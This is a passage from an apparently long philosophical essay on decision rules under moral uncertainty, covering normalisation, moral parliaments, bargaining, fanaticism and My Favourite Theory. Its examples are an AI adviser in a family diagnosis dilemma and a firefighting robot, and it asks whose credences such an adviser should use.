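The adviser now recommends saying nothing, although both theories score the original options as before and nobody is considering the lie. The lie scores so badly on the honesty theory that it stretches that theory's scale, shrinking the ten-point gap between telling and silence from 2.4 standard deviations to 0.5. The honesty theory therefore has less influence over the choice among the other three options. Range normalisation has the same defect. It gives a k of 5, and silence beats asking by 20 to 16.2.

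Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only over options that no other option beats on every theory. Asking beats the lie about a recovery on both theories, so the adviser would leave the lie out and k would return to 1.02. This fails if the lie is slightly better for the father's welfare than silence. With scores of −40 and 11, no other option beats the lie on both theories, so it counts towards the spread. k is then about 4.65, and the adviser still recommends saying nothing, which totals 18.6 against 15.4 for asking and −3.5 for the lie.

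Another possibility is to weight each option by a share of a fixed total when calculating the variance, as MacAskill and colleagues also do in the Borda Rule. If the three original options have equal shares, asking ranks first again once the lie's share falls below about 4.7%. But the advice then depends on those shares, which neither theory specifies.

Variance normalisation also removes much of MEC's appeal. When there are only two options, equalising the variances makes the difference in choiceworthiness between the options the same size under every theory. MEC then picks the option favoured by theories with more total credence, even if that total is 51% and the option is an atrocity according to the other theories.

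### The options at hand or all possible options

The problem of the added option arises because the adviser measures the spread over only the options it is considering, which is a narrow method in Sen's terminology. A broad method would measure it over every conceivable option, so k would be the same in every decision and mentioning a new option would not change it. Even a decision between two options could then matter more on one theory than on another.

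A broad method is difficult to carry out because the adviser would need to know how honesty and welfare scores are distributed over everything anyone could ever do, and how much weight to give each possibility. MacAskill and colleagues say that people would have no idea how to work this out, whereas they can at least roughly describe the options in front of them, which are all a narrow method needs. A narrow method also works better for theories on which many options cannot be ranked against each other. For these reasons, MacAskill and colleagues favour a narrow method, though they aren't confident.

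Sepielli objects that narrow methods are self-contradictory, since a welfare point cannot be worth both 1.02 and 5.64 honesty points. MacAskill and colleagues reply that k only sets how much the theories influence the decision at hand. It is not meant to describe how the theories compare, because in these cases there is no fact about how they compare. This removes the contradiction, but the daughter still receives different advice because of an option she would never take. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and say it would be reasonable to prefer a broad method because of it.

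Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that a broad method escapes the problem entirely. The set of all possible options will contain many that are terrible on every theory, and letting these determine the advice seems just as undesirable. A developer might compromise by fixing k from a large standard set of dilemmas. The advice would then be stable across conversations, but it would depend on who chose the set.

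### Do voting and bargaining avoid the problem?

Newberry and Ord hold that the moral parliament makes no comparisons of choiceworthiness between theories, since a theory's power depends only on its credence. To judge a deal, a welfare delegate only needs to know how good asking is, by her own theory, compared with silence and telling. Two people can swap a lamp for a chair without anyone knowing who wanted the exchange more. Similarly, giving each citizen one vote doesn't imply that all citizens feel equally strongly.

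The same defence applies to the Nash bargaining solution, which does not change when one theory's scores are multiplied by 100. It can also pass the test that variance normalisation fails. If the disagreement point is the lottery between the theories' favourite options, inventing a recovery changes neither the lottery nor the best deal, so the solution is still a 14/15 chance of asking and a 1/15 chance of telling. Greaves considers whether Nash bargaining is just MEC with exchange rates derived from the structure of the theories. She rejects this view because bargaining can rank a lottery above each of its prizes.

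One can object that voting and bargaining do settle how much one theory's gap counts against another's, by giving theories equal standing per unit of credence. For the Nash solution, this exchange rate can be calculated. The agreement that the Nash solution selects would also rank at least as high as any other under MEC if the adviser treated each theory's gain over the disagreement point as equally large. In the Diagnosis case, the gains are 1.2 honesty points and 1.6 welfare points, which implies a k of 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. At exactly this value, asking and telling are equally good under MEC, so a mixture of the two is also acceptable.

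The implied rate can also move in the same way as under variance normalisation. Suppose the disagreement point is each theory's worst score. Before anyone mentions the invented recovery, that point is (0, 0), the bargaining solution is to ask, and the implied k is 7/6, or about 1.17. Afterwards the point is (−40, 0), and silence has the highest Nash product, about 23.0 against 20.6 for asking. Its gains over the disagreement point are 40 and 10, so the implied k is 4. In Abdullah's grant programme, with equal credences, the rat experiment switches his choice from eradicating the disease to cash transfers both under variance normalisation and when the theories bargain from their worst scores.

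Defenders of bargaining can reply that this k results from the agreement, so the adviser need not know it beforehand, just as market prices emerge from trade without anyone measuring buyers' pleasure. But the k in variance normalisation is the result of a calculation too, and MacAskill and colleagues likewise deny that it describes a real comparison. If that is enough to answer the charge against bargaining, it also answers the charge against normalised MEC. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the two approaches closely related, and Greaves concedes that bargaining is also sensitive to what one counts as the full range of options. Newberry and Ord similarly compare the parliament's choice between voting on one decision and voting on many to the choice between narrow and broad normalisation.

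The objection is therefore right that each method needs some rule for how much influence a theory gets, though it doesn't show that bargainers or delegates must hold beliefs about the relative size of moral gaps. Each rule starts from a form of equality. Variance normalisation equalises the spread of the theories' choiceworthiness values, the parliament gives theories with equal credence equal numbers of delegates, and Plant gives them equal resources. Nothing in the theories themselves determines which kind of equality to use.

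Equal standing also limits what "high stakes" can mean. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt distinguish two senses: a decision can matter more on one theory than on another, or it can matter more than usual on a single theory. Bargaining can respond only to the second, as it does when Jenny bargains over both of her choices together. In the meat-eating example, which involves only one choice, variance normalisation gives the majority's answer, as the parliament does. An adviser who recommended abstaining because of the stakes would have to accept that the wrong on one view is larger than the slight loss on the other.

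## Avoiding fanaticism and staying consistent

If an adviser compares stakes across theories, a theory with very low credence can control its recommendations, a problem known as fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with FROBO, a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two burning rooms. One person has collapsed in the room on the right. Four people live in the room on the left, and there is a 50% chance that they are still inside.

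FROBO has a credence of 0.99 in a form of utilitarianism that favours saving the larger expected number of people, and 0.01 in a deontological theory with a very strong duty to save anyone in immediate danger. All the scores are negative because people may die either way.

| Option | Utilitarianism (0.99) | Deontology (0.01) | EC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

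MEC sends FROBO to the right, against utilitarianism, which has almost all the credence. The gap between the two rooms is 1 point under utilitarianism and 9,000 points under deontology, so deontology would prevail with any credence above 1 in 9,001, or about 0.011%. If deontology's scores were a thousand times larger, about a thousandth of that credence would be enough. Sensitivity to stakes looked like a strength of MEC in the case of Susan's vial, but MEC has no built-in limit on how far high stakes can make up for low credence.

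### Accepting, excluding or limiting extreme stakes

The philosopher Jacob Ross, who first raised the problem, suggested either accepting the result or denying that anyone should have more than an infinitesimal credence in a theory with such extreme stakes. MacAskill and colleagues reject both replies. They think absolutism is false, but giving it no credence would mean that no evidence could ever change one's mind. They can imagine evidence that could, such as all one's intellectual peers becoming absolutists after long reflection. Accepting the result does not help either when theories assign infinite values, because MEC then often gives no recommendation.

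Baker (2024) writes in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* that even if MEC could handle infinite values, accepting fanaticism would make it a top priority to find out which high-stakes theories are most plausible, and the search for ever larger infinities would lead from philosophy into comparative religion and mysticism. An AI adviser that accepted fanaticism would also be easy to manipulate. In the thought experiment Pascal's Mugging, a stranger promises an astronomically large benefit in return for someone's wallet. A user could similarly manipulate an adviser by describing a moral theory with enormous stakes, if the adviser gave that theory even a tiny credence.

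Another reply is to limit how high the stakes can go. The limit has to be part of the decision rule, because some plausible moral theories have no upper or lower limit. Under total utilitarianism, for example, each additional happy person adds as much value as the last. Baker considers a rule that first converts every score x into 100 × tanh(x/100), which is close to x when x is near 0 and levels off at 100 and −100. In FROBO's case, −1 and −2 hardly change, while −1,000 and −10,000 both become almost exactly −100. The totals are then −1.99 for the left room and −2.98 for the right, so FROBO goes left.

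The limit avoids fanaticism here by treating −1,000 and −10,000 as equal. FROBO would still go left if deontology had a credence of 0.49, even though the choice matters 9,000 times as much under that theory. Baker makes this objection with a similar example, and adds that a person who takes moral uncertainty seriously should also be unsure whether the limit is right. If that person weighs MEC against the limited rule by how much is at stake under each, MEC will tend to win, because its totals can grow indefinitely.

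This second objection counts against MacAskill and colleagues' main reply, that a solution for factual uncertainty should also work for moral uncertainty. A limit might work for someone who is sure it is correct, but the theory is meant to accommodate doubts of this kind. Baker mentions one way to avoid the objection, by holding that people should follow the correct decision theory whether or not they know which one it is.

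Being more cautious about risk makes FROBO's case worse. In one of her examples of risk aversion, Lara Buchak squares the probability of avoiding the worst outcome. The left room then scores −10,000 + 0.99² × 9,999, or about −200, and the right room scores about −22, which doubles the gap in favour of the right room.

An adviser could instead exclude theories that it knows to be false, just as most people know that the mugger is lying. Baker replies that we do not know every high-stakes theory to be false. On a universal scale, any theory has "amplifications", which rank options the same way and give the same reasons but multiply the stakes. Suppose the adviser in the Diagnosis case gives a credence of 0.0001 to a version of the welfare theory with stakes a million times larger. That version alone adds 1,000 to the total for silence and 600 to the total for asking, while the original totals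 were all below 7. Any judgment about a particular case that counted against the amplified version would count equally against the original.

Normalisation is the most thorough remedy, because FROBO would then follow whichever theory it had more credence in. But it removes differences in stakes that most people would want to keep. Baker imagines someone who divides her credence equally between Peter Singer's demanding view of charity and Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion whose main teaching is to take it easy. After normalisation, she has as much reason to go bowling as to help the very poor.

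### Theories that cannot rank the options

A theory can also cause problems by comparing too few options. MacAskill and colleagues call this infectious incomparability. In its mild form, a theory leaves some pairs of options unranked, such as becoming an excellent clarinettist and becoming an excellent philosopher. In its radical form, a theory leaves the options unranked in almost every important choice. On one such view, there is no fact about how one person's wellbeing compares with another's, so one option is better than another only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.

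MEC needs numbers for every theory. One solution is to try every set of numbers that fits the comparisons a theory does make, and to recommend one option over another only if its expected choiceworthiness is higher every time. This works reasonably well for mild incomparability, but less well for the radical form. MacAskill and colleagues consider someone with 99.99% credence in utilitarianism and 0.01% in the view about wellbeing. She can save a hundred lives, worth 1,000,000 under utilitarianism, or prevent a different person's headache, worth 1. The radical view allows any numbers, including 1 for the lives and a trillion for the headache. With those numbers, expected choiceworthiness is about 100 million for preventing the headache and about 1 million for saving the lives. Other numbers give the opposite result, so the adviser can't recommend saving the hundred lives.

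MacAskill and colleagues respond that there is no reason to put these invented numbers on the same scale as utilitarianism. They rescale each set of numbers to have the same variance as the utilitarian scores. Even the numbers most favourable to the headache then produce a gap about as large as the utilitarian one, so the 99.99% credence determines the result.

Tarsney objected that some incomparabilist theories seem to share a scale with utilitarianism. A theory might value pleasure exactly as a utilitarian does but hold that beauty cannot be compared with pleasure. MacAskill and colleagues are not convinced that it is wrong to treat such a theory as incomparable with utilitarianism, but they suggest that variance normalisation could also be used between incomparable values within a theory. A voting parliament limits fanaticism more simply, because a theory with 0.01% credence has one delegate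 in 10,000.

### Ignoring the most extreme scores

Szabo and colleagues argue that MEC's weakness was well known but that nobody had defined fanaticism mathematically. Their definition has three parts:

- A group of theories is *dominant* if it produces the same ranking of options on its own as all the theories do together, while the remaining theories would produce a different ranking.
- A decision rule is *k-fanatical* if, for any initial theories and any options, one could add theories with a total credence of at most k that would be dominant. Here k is between 0 and 0.5.
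- A rule is *Pascalian* if it is k-fanatical for every such k, however small.

The words "any initial theories and any options" distinguish fanaticism from tie-breaking. If two theories with equal credence cancel each other out, a third with a credence of 0.01 may reasonably settle the question.

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) is provably Pascalian, meaning that a theory can determine the whole ranking of options however small its credence. Suppose we add a theory with credence k to any set of theories and divide its scores by k. MEC multiplies those scores by k, so the credence cancels out, and if the scores are far enough apart, the new theory determines the whole ranking. Maximin, which selects the option whose lowest score on any theory is highest, is also provably Pascalian. If one theory scores every option lower than any other theory does, it supplies all the lowest scores,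 whatever its credence.

They propose two alternatives, both borrowed from statistics. Highest Median gives each option the credence-weighted median of its scores, so that at most half of the credence belongs to theories that score it higher, and at most half to theories that score it lower. The k-trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest scores for each option, up to a total credence of k at each end, then applies MEC to the rest. With k = 0.1, FROBO discards the deontological scores and goes left, as it does under Highest Median.

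The results are theorems, and the paper includes no simulations. Highest Median is not k-fanatical for any k below 0.5, while the k-trimmed mean resists theories with a total credence of k or less but not those with more. Each proof of resistance uses a single counterexample, in which one theory scores two options 1 and 0 and no added minority can change the result. One counterexample is all the definition requires, but it shows only that a minority cannot change the result in every case, not how often one would in realistic decisions.

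Both rules have drawbacks. Under Highest Median, any theory with a credence above 0.5 determines the recommendation by itself, as Szabo and colleagues acknowledge. In the Diagnosis case, the adviser would recommend telling the father everything, however bad this was on the welfare theory. The trimmed mean with k = 0.1 discards nothing in that case and recommends asking, as MEC does. But its results can change abruptly with a small change in credence. Deontology has no influence if FROBO's credence in it is 0.10, but at 0.11 it determines the decision, with totals of about −1,101 for the left room and −112 for the right.

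The rules also require more information than MEC. The theories must share a zero point as well as a unit, because moving one theory's zero point can change which score is the median or which scores are trimmed.

Later work has not settled whether these rules are better than MEC. Baker agrees that fanaticism is a serious problem for MEC but does not discuss medians or trimmed means. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) use the same framework for a different purpose. They propose lowering the credence in a theory for particular options when circumstances make its verdict unreliable. For example, a robot with little time to calculate might give less weight to a utilitarian prediction about one room than about the other.

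Szabo and Modgil show that when credences in the theories differ between options, MEC can select an option that every theory ranks lower. Suppose utilitarianism scores the left room 100 and the right room 90, while deontology scores them 10 and 5. If the credences in utilitarianism and deontology are 0.1 and 0.9 for the left room but 0.5 each for the right, the left room totals 19 and the right room 47.5, so MEC selects the right room. Szabo and Modgil regard this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern present in every group reverses when the groups are combined. They do not think it is necessarily a defect.

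### Majorities that form a cycle

A parliament avoids fanaticism because a theory gets no extra delegates for assigning higher stakes to a choice. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that avoiding fanaticism this way leads to inconsistent recommendations. In their example, three theories with equal credence rank three options as follows.

| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
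| A | Best | Worst | Second |
| B | Second | Best | Worst |
| C | Worst | Second | Best |

Theories 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B with two thirds of the votes. B beats C by the same margin, with the support of theories 1 and 2, and C beats A with the support of theories 2 and 3. This is a moral version of the Condorcet paradox from voting theory, in which each theory has a consistent ranking but the majority's preferences form a cycle.

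If someone started with C and asked an adviser about one exchange at a time, the adviser would tell her to swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C. If each swap cost her £10, she would end up with C again and be £30 poorer. A single vote on all three options does not produce an answer either, because each gets a third of the votes.

MEC on a fixed common scale can't produce such a cycle because each option has one total, and Highest Median can't either. My Favourite Option can, and so can MEC with variance normalisation over only the options at hand, because it follows the majority when there are two options. Cycles are therefore a drawback of several methods that give theories equal standing, not just of parliaments.

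### Three majorities and a loss for everyone

Separate votes can also lead to a combination of decisions that is worse than rejecting every proposal, according to every theory. Suppose three theories with equal credence are used to judge three proposals. Each proposal is worth +1 on two of the theories and −5 on the third, and the third theory is different for each proposal. Rejecting a proposal is worth 0.

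| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 | Votes in favour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposal 1 | +1 | +1 | −5 | 2/3 |
| Proposal 2 | +1 | −5 | +1 | 2/3 |
| Proposal 3 | −5 | +1 | +1 | 2/3 |
| All three adopted | −3 | −3 | −3 | |
| None adopted | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

If the parliament considers each proposal alone, each passes with two thirds of the vote, because delegates who face a single yes-or-no motion have nothing to trade. Every theory then ends up at −3, when rejecting all three proposals would have left it at 0. Highest Median also passes all three, because each has a median score of 1. MEC rejects all three if the theories share a scale, because each proposal has an expected choiceworthiness of −1.

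An AI adviser that answers one question at a time could easily do this. Suppose a hospice director asks about the three proposals in separate conversations, and the adviser keeps no memory between them. It holds a new vote each time and recommends all three. Each answer is defensible under the parliament's rules, and the problem isn't visible in any single conversation.

To fix this, the adviser would have to remember the delegates' promises as well as its past answers, so that a delegate who gave up a small gain on one proposal could count on the others to do the same on later ones. A record of past answers alone would not be enough. After the first two proposals, the theories stand at +2, −4 and −4, but theories 2 and 3 still gain a point each from the third, so their delegates vote for it.

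If all three proposals are on one agenda, the delegates can agree to reject them all, which gives every theory a score of 0. Without that deal, they expect each proposal to have a two-thirds chance of passing, which gives every theory an expected score of −2.

An adviser without memory could approximate this deal with a standing rule. Suppose the delegates must agree on a policy before they know which proposals will come up, and each theory is equally likely to be the loser. Each delegate then expects an average of −1 from a proposal of this kind, measured on their own theory's scale, so they would all agree to reject such proposals. But this depends on the losses being spread among the theories, because a delegate who expected to be in the majority every time would have no reason to accept the policy.

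### How much to decide at once

Newberry and Ord describe the choice of agenda as a dilemma. If the parliament votes on narrow questions one at a time, delegates can't give up influence over a decision that matters little to their theory in exchange for influence over a later one that matters a great deal, so the parliament misses trades that would be better by every theory's standards. The problem shrinks as the agenda grows, and disappears if a single vote covers every decision the person will ever face. But nobody could work out the result of such a vote, because even 20 yes-or-no decisions can be combined in more than a million ways, and most people don't know what decisions they will face next year.

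Newberry and Ord recommend common sense, which in practice means convening the parliament for decisions with significant moral stakes and reasonably clear options. This makes the method usable but doesn't rule out the hospice director's result. Kaczmarek and colleagues address the same problem for bargaining by considering together whatever a person can decide on now. That would put the three proposals on one agenda only if the director knew about all of them at the start. A developer could have the adviser ask whether related decisions are coming up, which would catch some of these cases.

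### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Newberry and Ord call intransitivity "almost a necessary price" of avoiding fanaticism. They rely on the philosopher Nick Beckstead's 2013 argument about factual uncertainty, which Beckstead and Thomas develop further in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023). In the argument, someone on her deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and lowering the probability by 0.1%. Every exchange looks like an improvement. But after 50,000 of them, she has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she almost certainly dies that night.

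Any way of evaluating such gambles must have at least one of three properties:

- It is *reckless* if, for any certain payoff and any tiny probability, there is a large enough finite prize that makes the gamble better than the certain payoff.
- It is *timid* if some slight reduction in the probability of a payoff outweighs any increase in its size, however strictly one defines "slight".
- It is *intransitive* if A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

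The proof follows the devil's offers. If a method is not timid, a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight drop in probability. A finite number of such steps can lower the probability from 1 to any positive value. If the method is also transitive, it must rank the last gamble above the certain payoff, so it is reckless.

The argument requires that payoffs can be arbitrarily large and that probabilities can fall in small steps, but it does not require expected utility theory. Under expected value theory, a method is reckless if value has no upper limit and timid if it has one.

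Recklessness and timidity are both unattractive. Beckstead and Thomas show that, on weak further assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any certain finite payoff. A timid person's best choice can depend on how well things went in distant places and times that she can't affect, because that may determine how close the total value is to its limit.

Applying the argument directly to moral uncertainty would mean replacing probabilities with credences and payoffs with stakes. Each step would then involve a theory with slightly less credence and much higher stakes, which makes sense only if stakes can be compared across theories. Newberry and Ord say it is contested whether such comparisons are possible even in principle, and they do not prove a moral version of the result.

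If the theories do share a scale, the three properties still help classify the rules. MEC is reckless. My Favourite Theory and Highest Median are transitive but timid in the moral sense. When two theories disagree and the credence in one drops from 0.51 to 0.49, that theory no longer determines the choice, however much its stakes increase. A parliament that votes on two options at a time is timid for the same reason, and also intransitive. A rule can therefore avoid both fanaticism and cycles, as long as it is sometimes insensitive to how much is at stake.

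Beckstead and Thomas also give a separate argument that starts from moral uncertainty itself. Suppose that each theory a person finds credible ranks gambles by expected utility, and that her own preferences do too. Suppose also that she prefers one gamble to another whenever it is better on some theory and at least as good on all the others. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that her utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with a positive weight on each:

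u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

A reckless theory's utility function has no upper limit. If the weighted sum includes such a theory, the sum has no upper limit either, however small that theory's weight, unless other theories cancel it out. So someone almost certain that timidity is correct must still be reckless if she gives any credence to a reckless theory.

Beckstead and Thomas note that this could count as an objection to using expected utility theory for moral uncertainty. My Favourite Theory avoids the conclusion because it violates two of the assumptions. A parliament with cyclical majorities also avoids it, because no utility function fits its preferences. Nash bargaining avoids it by violating the Independence axiom.

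A blog post written in response to them, *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), rejects the idea that people need a theory for such cases. On this view, formal decision theory stops working when values are huge, and people can put it aside without being irrational, as they have done for most of history. Putting it aside is easier for a person than for an automated adviser, because the developer has to specify in advance when the adviser should stop calculating and what it should do instead. A rule to stop whenever the stakes exceed some threshold works much like a limit on value and can hide the same differences in stakes.

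## Should credences decide, and whose credences?

MEC, the moral parliament and bargaining all give a moral theory influence in proportion to its credence. Some philosophers reject that starting point and hold that what a person ought to do depends on which moral theory is true, regardless of her doubts about it.

### Acting on the true morality

Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, uses a argument about blame to reject the view that moral credences matter, which she calls Uncertaintism. If credences determine what people should do, then someone who is certain of a false moral view should do what it requires. People are to blame only for acts that they should not have done, given everything they believed. Harman's example is Anne, who gives her dying husband poison that she has every reason to think is a cure. Anne is not to blame. By the same reasoning, people who are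 certain of a monstrous moral view would not be to blame for acting on it. Harman thinks they are to blame, so she concludes that Uncertaintism is false. She acknowledges that this judgment is controversial and defends it without claiming to prove it.

On Harman's alternative, Actualism, what a person should do usually depends on the true morality and on that person's beliefs about the non-moral facts. Harman describes Bernard, a slaveholder in the early 1800s, who is 90% sure that he must beat slaves who disobey and 10% sure that beating them is deeply wrong. MEC could imply that he should refrain because of the 10%. Harman agrees that he should refrain, but her reason is that he knows he would be beating captive people, which is in fact wrong.

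The two views conflict in the case of Bob, who has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After hearing some conservative speeches, he is 10% sure that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong. Under MEC, he should break his promise if the wrong would be grave enough. Harman thinks he should teach her, and that she could reasonably resent him if he refused.

*How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, a 2017 reply by Andrew Sepielli, focuses on the credences people ought to have given their evidence, rather than the ones they happen to have. On this view, a slaveholder's certainty would not excuse his actions if his evidence did not support it, and Bob could disregard the speeches if they gave him no good reason to believe them. This is a plausible answer to both cases, but it means that an adviser can't simply ask Bob how confident he is,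 because someone has to judge what the evidence supports.

In *Running Risks Morally*, Weatherson (2014) denies that moral recklessness is wrong as such. In his example, Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and is fairly sure but not certain that an unmarked bottle contains syrup rather than arsenic. Martha wants a steak and has concluded from her reading, also without certainty, that eating meat is permissible. Weatherson stipulates that both women are right. He thinks Carla would still do something seriously wrong if she used the syrup, because she would be risking people's lives, but that Martha may eat the steak.

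One of his arguments concerns the principle that it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when another is definitely permissible. Suppose Martha is sure of this principle, sure that eating vegetables is permissible, and almost sure that eating steak is. She can then deduce that eating the steak is wrong, so she can't coherently remain almost sure that it is permissible. No one who accepts the principle could coherently be unsure about a hard moral question of this kind.

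MEC does not rely on that principle. It can recommend the steak if the chance of wrongdoing is small enough and there is some reason to eat it. MacAskill and colleagues also call the better option "appropriate" rather than "permissible", which blocks the deduction. Weatherson anticipates a change of vocabulary, considering a version on which Martha's choice is irrational but not immoral, and says that this doesn't sound like the right conclusion. So his argument is strongest against the advice to always play it safe. To work against MEC, it needs a sharp line between Carla's kind of doubt and Martha's, and that line is hard to draw in the case of the diner who cannot tell whether her doubt about chickens is factual or moral.

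Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, asks why anyone would want a sense of "ought" that takes moral doubt into account. He lists three reasons for wanting one that takes factual doubt into account:

- People often can't find out the relevant facts.
- They need guidance that they can use.
- Blameless ignorance of the facts usually excuses them.

He tentatively suggests that these reasons may not carry over to morality. If people can in principle work out fundamental moral truths by reflection alone, those truths are not out of reach in the way that the contents of a bottle can be.

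He also doubts that any single framework can represent every reasonable moral theory. Suppose someone is almost certain that giving to charity is admirable but optional, and has a tiny credence in a mild egoism on which keeping the money is slightly better. If giving and keeping score equally on the first theory, MEC implies that she should keep the money, however small her credence in egoism. If giving scores higher, MEC implies that she is required to give, even though she is almost certain that giving is optional. A defender of MEC has to accept one of these results or find another way to represent the first theory.

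An AI developer can't solve the problem by telling the adviser to follow the true moral theory, because the developer doesn't know which theory is true. It could choose the procedure that would most often lead to right advice. But to estimate which procedure that is, it would need credences in the theories, as well as a judgment of how well each procedure does if each theory is true. On Harman's view, a developer who chose a procedure conscientiously could still be to blame for the bad advice it produced.

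### Defending My Favourite Theory

One way to give credences a much smaller role is to use them only to pick a theory. *In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman, 2014) argues that following the most likely theory leads to consistent choices over time and requires no comparisons of value between theories. It claims that some of the main rivals can lead a person through a cycle of swaps that leaves them worse off, and that the others require such comparisons.

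Gustafsson and Torpman's version repairs some smaller defects. Suppose a person's favourite theory, in which she has a credence of 0.6, permits both of her options, while the other theory forbids one of them. Under the simple rule, she may choose either, although one is certainly permissible and the other might be wrong. Gustafsson and Torpman tell her to consult her second-favourite theory when her favourite permits all her options, then her third, and so on.

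The division problem, which Tracy's case illustrated, is harder to repair. Suppose someone has 90% credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten versions that differ slightly about what wellbeing is, and 10% in egoism, the view that she should do what is best for herself. Her credence in each version is only 9%, so egoism is her favourite theory. She should then keep her money even if all ten versions require her to give it away.

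Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, replies that this objection must rely on one of two ideas. One is My Favourite Option, which can lead people to make cyclical choices. The other is that the ten versions belong together, but then there must be a correct way of grouping theories, and My Favourite Theory can adopt it.

The reply doesn't solve the problem, because nobody has supplied the correct grouping. Grouping theories that agree about the choice at hand would turn My Favourite Theory into My Favourite Option. Gustafsson and Torpman's rule separates the ten versions again, because they could disagree about some future choice. Gustafsson adds that a theory may deserve a low credence because it contains an arbitrary detail, such as the exact weight it gives to the worse off. But the person in the example has presumably allowed for that already, and she still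 has 90% credence that some version of utilitarianism is true. MacAskill and colleagues can also reject both of his ideas, since MEC sometimes recommends an act that is almost certainly wrong in order to avoid the risk of something much worse.

But Gustafsson now rejects My Favourite Theory, for a different reason. Suppose a person divides her credence equally between two theories and is about to read a new argument that will raise her credence in one of them to 0.6. She doesn't yet know which. After reading it, she will choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a bold option, worth 5 on the theory the argument supports and 1 on the other.

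Under My Favourite Theory, she chooses the bold option in either case. Whichever theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will support it, so this plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on that theory. Always choosing the safe option is worth 4 on either theory. She can therefore see in advance that My Favourite Theory leads her to follow a plan that is worse by the standards of both theories. This comparison requires no exchange rate between the theories, because each expected value uses only one theory's scores.

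Gustafsson extends the argument to My Favourite Option, the Borda Rule and variance normalisation. This is a serious problem for MacAskill and colleagues, who rely on the last two. MEC with a fixed common scale avoids the problem. If the two scales are equal, the bold option has an expected choiceworthiness of 3.4 at the time of choice, so MEC picks the safe option.

Newberry and Ord's parliament would also make the mistake if it voted only after the person had read the argument, because 60 of the 100 delegates would want the bold option and the other 40 would have nothing to trade. Delegates who settled the plan beforehand would do better. Each side would prefer to be bold only when the argument supports its own theory, but a lottery between those two plans gives each side an expected score of 3.7, so both would agree to choose the safe option and score 4.

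### Whose credences should an adviser use?

The choice of weights matters only if it changes the advice. In the Diagnosis case, let c be the credence in the honesty theory, so that the welfare theory has 1 − c. With equal scales, the expected choiceworthiness of each option is

- 10c for telling him everything;
- 7c + 6(1 − c) = 6 + c for asking him how much he wants to know;
- 10(1 − c) for saying nothing.

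As c rises, MEC switches from silence to asking at c = 4/11 (about 0.36), where 6 + c = 10 − 10c, and from asking to telling at c = 2/3, where 10c = 6 + c.

MacAskill and colleagues don't assume that people have exact credences, and the adviser doesn't need an exact figure here, because every value from 0.37 to 0.66 leads to the same recommendation, which is to ask. But credences of 0.3 and 0.7 from two different sources lead to opposite recommendations, neither of which is to ask.

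The user's own credences are the natural choice if the adviser's task is to help her act conscientiously by her own standards. Theories of moral uncertainty mostly address this situation, in which one person faces a decision and has her own doubts. Szabo and Modgil imagine how an assistant might learn a user's weights through conversation. Sally is choosing between holidays in Malaga and Lanzarote, and prefers Malaga for its smaller carbon footprint. Her assistant, PAL, points out that she has previously insisted on good-value hotels, which favours Lanzarote. She answers that sustainability matters more this time because she will hardly be in the hotel, and PAL records this for later.

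That works well for a holiday, but Harman's example of Bob shows the danger in more serious cases. An adviser that adopted Bob's 10% credence could tell him to break his promise to his daughter, who has no say in his credences. A user could also choose weights that produce the answer she wants. If the daughter in the Diagnosis case would rather avoid a painful conversation, she only has to report a credence of 0.65 in the welfare theory. MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether a theory of moral uncertainty should use a person's actual credences or those she ought to have. An adviser has to choose between the two, because only the second would let it question Bob's figure.

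If the developer sets the weights, users with the same problem get the same treatment, and outsiders can examine and criticise the weights if the developer publishes them. The developer is also responsible for what its product recommends. However, building an AI model doesn't make a company an authority on ethics, and the company may have a commercial interest in advice that people like to hear. Any mistake in its weights would affect every user, whereas mistakes in users' own credences would differ from person to person.

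Moral philosophers have spent years examining the arguments, but the share of them who accept a theory is not the probability that it is true. Suppose 60 out of 100 philosophers accept the honesty theory and 40 accept the welfare theory, and that the two theories seemed equally likely beforehand. If each philosopher had reached a view independently and had a 55% chance of being right, the 20-vote majority would justify a credence of about 0.98 in the honesty theory. If their opinions were no better than guesses, the credence should stay at 0.5. The adviser would recommend telling everything in the first case and asking in the second. It would also recommend asking if it used 60% as its credence. Nobody knows how reliable or independent philosophers are, so a survey of them cannot determine the credences without further assumptions.

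Surveys of the public can show what the people who live with an adviser's recommendations think, which matters if those people should have some influence over the adviser. They are weaker evidence about which theory is true, since most respondents have spent little time on the question. The results also depend on who is asked. Szabo and Modgil treat credences as a proxy for the proportion of people who support each theory, but they warn that researchers usually measure this support with dilemmas that leave out details of real decisions.

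The remaining candidate is the model's own credences. A model can produce a figure for any theory and any question, including those no survey has covered, and it could in principle revise the figure given a good argument. But its credences come from its training, so they partly reflect choices its developer made without examining them as moral claims. Models also disagree with one another, and their advice can change with a user's wording. A stated credence that moved from 0.3 to 0.7 with the wording would be worse than a fixed figure of 0.5, because whether the father learned the truth would depend on how his daughter phrased her question.

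### The probability of truth and a share of influence

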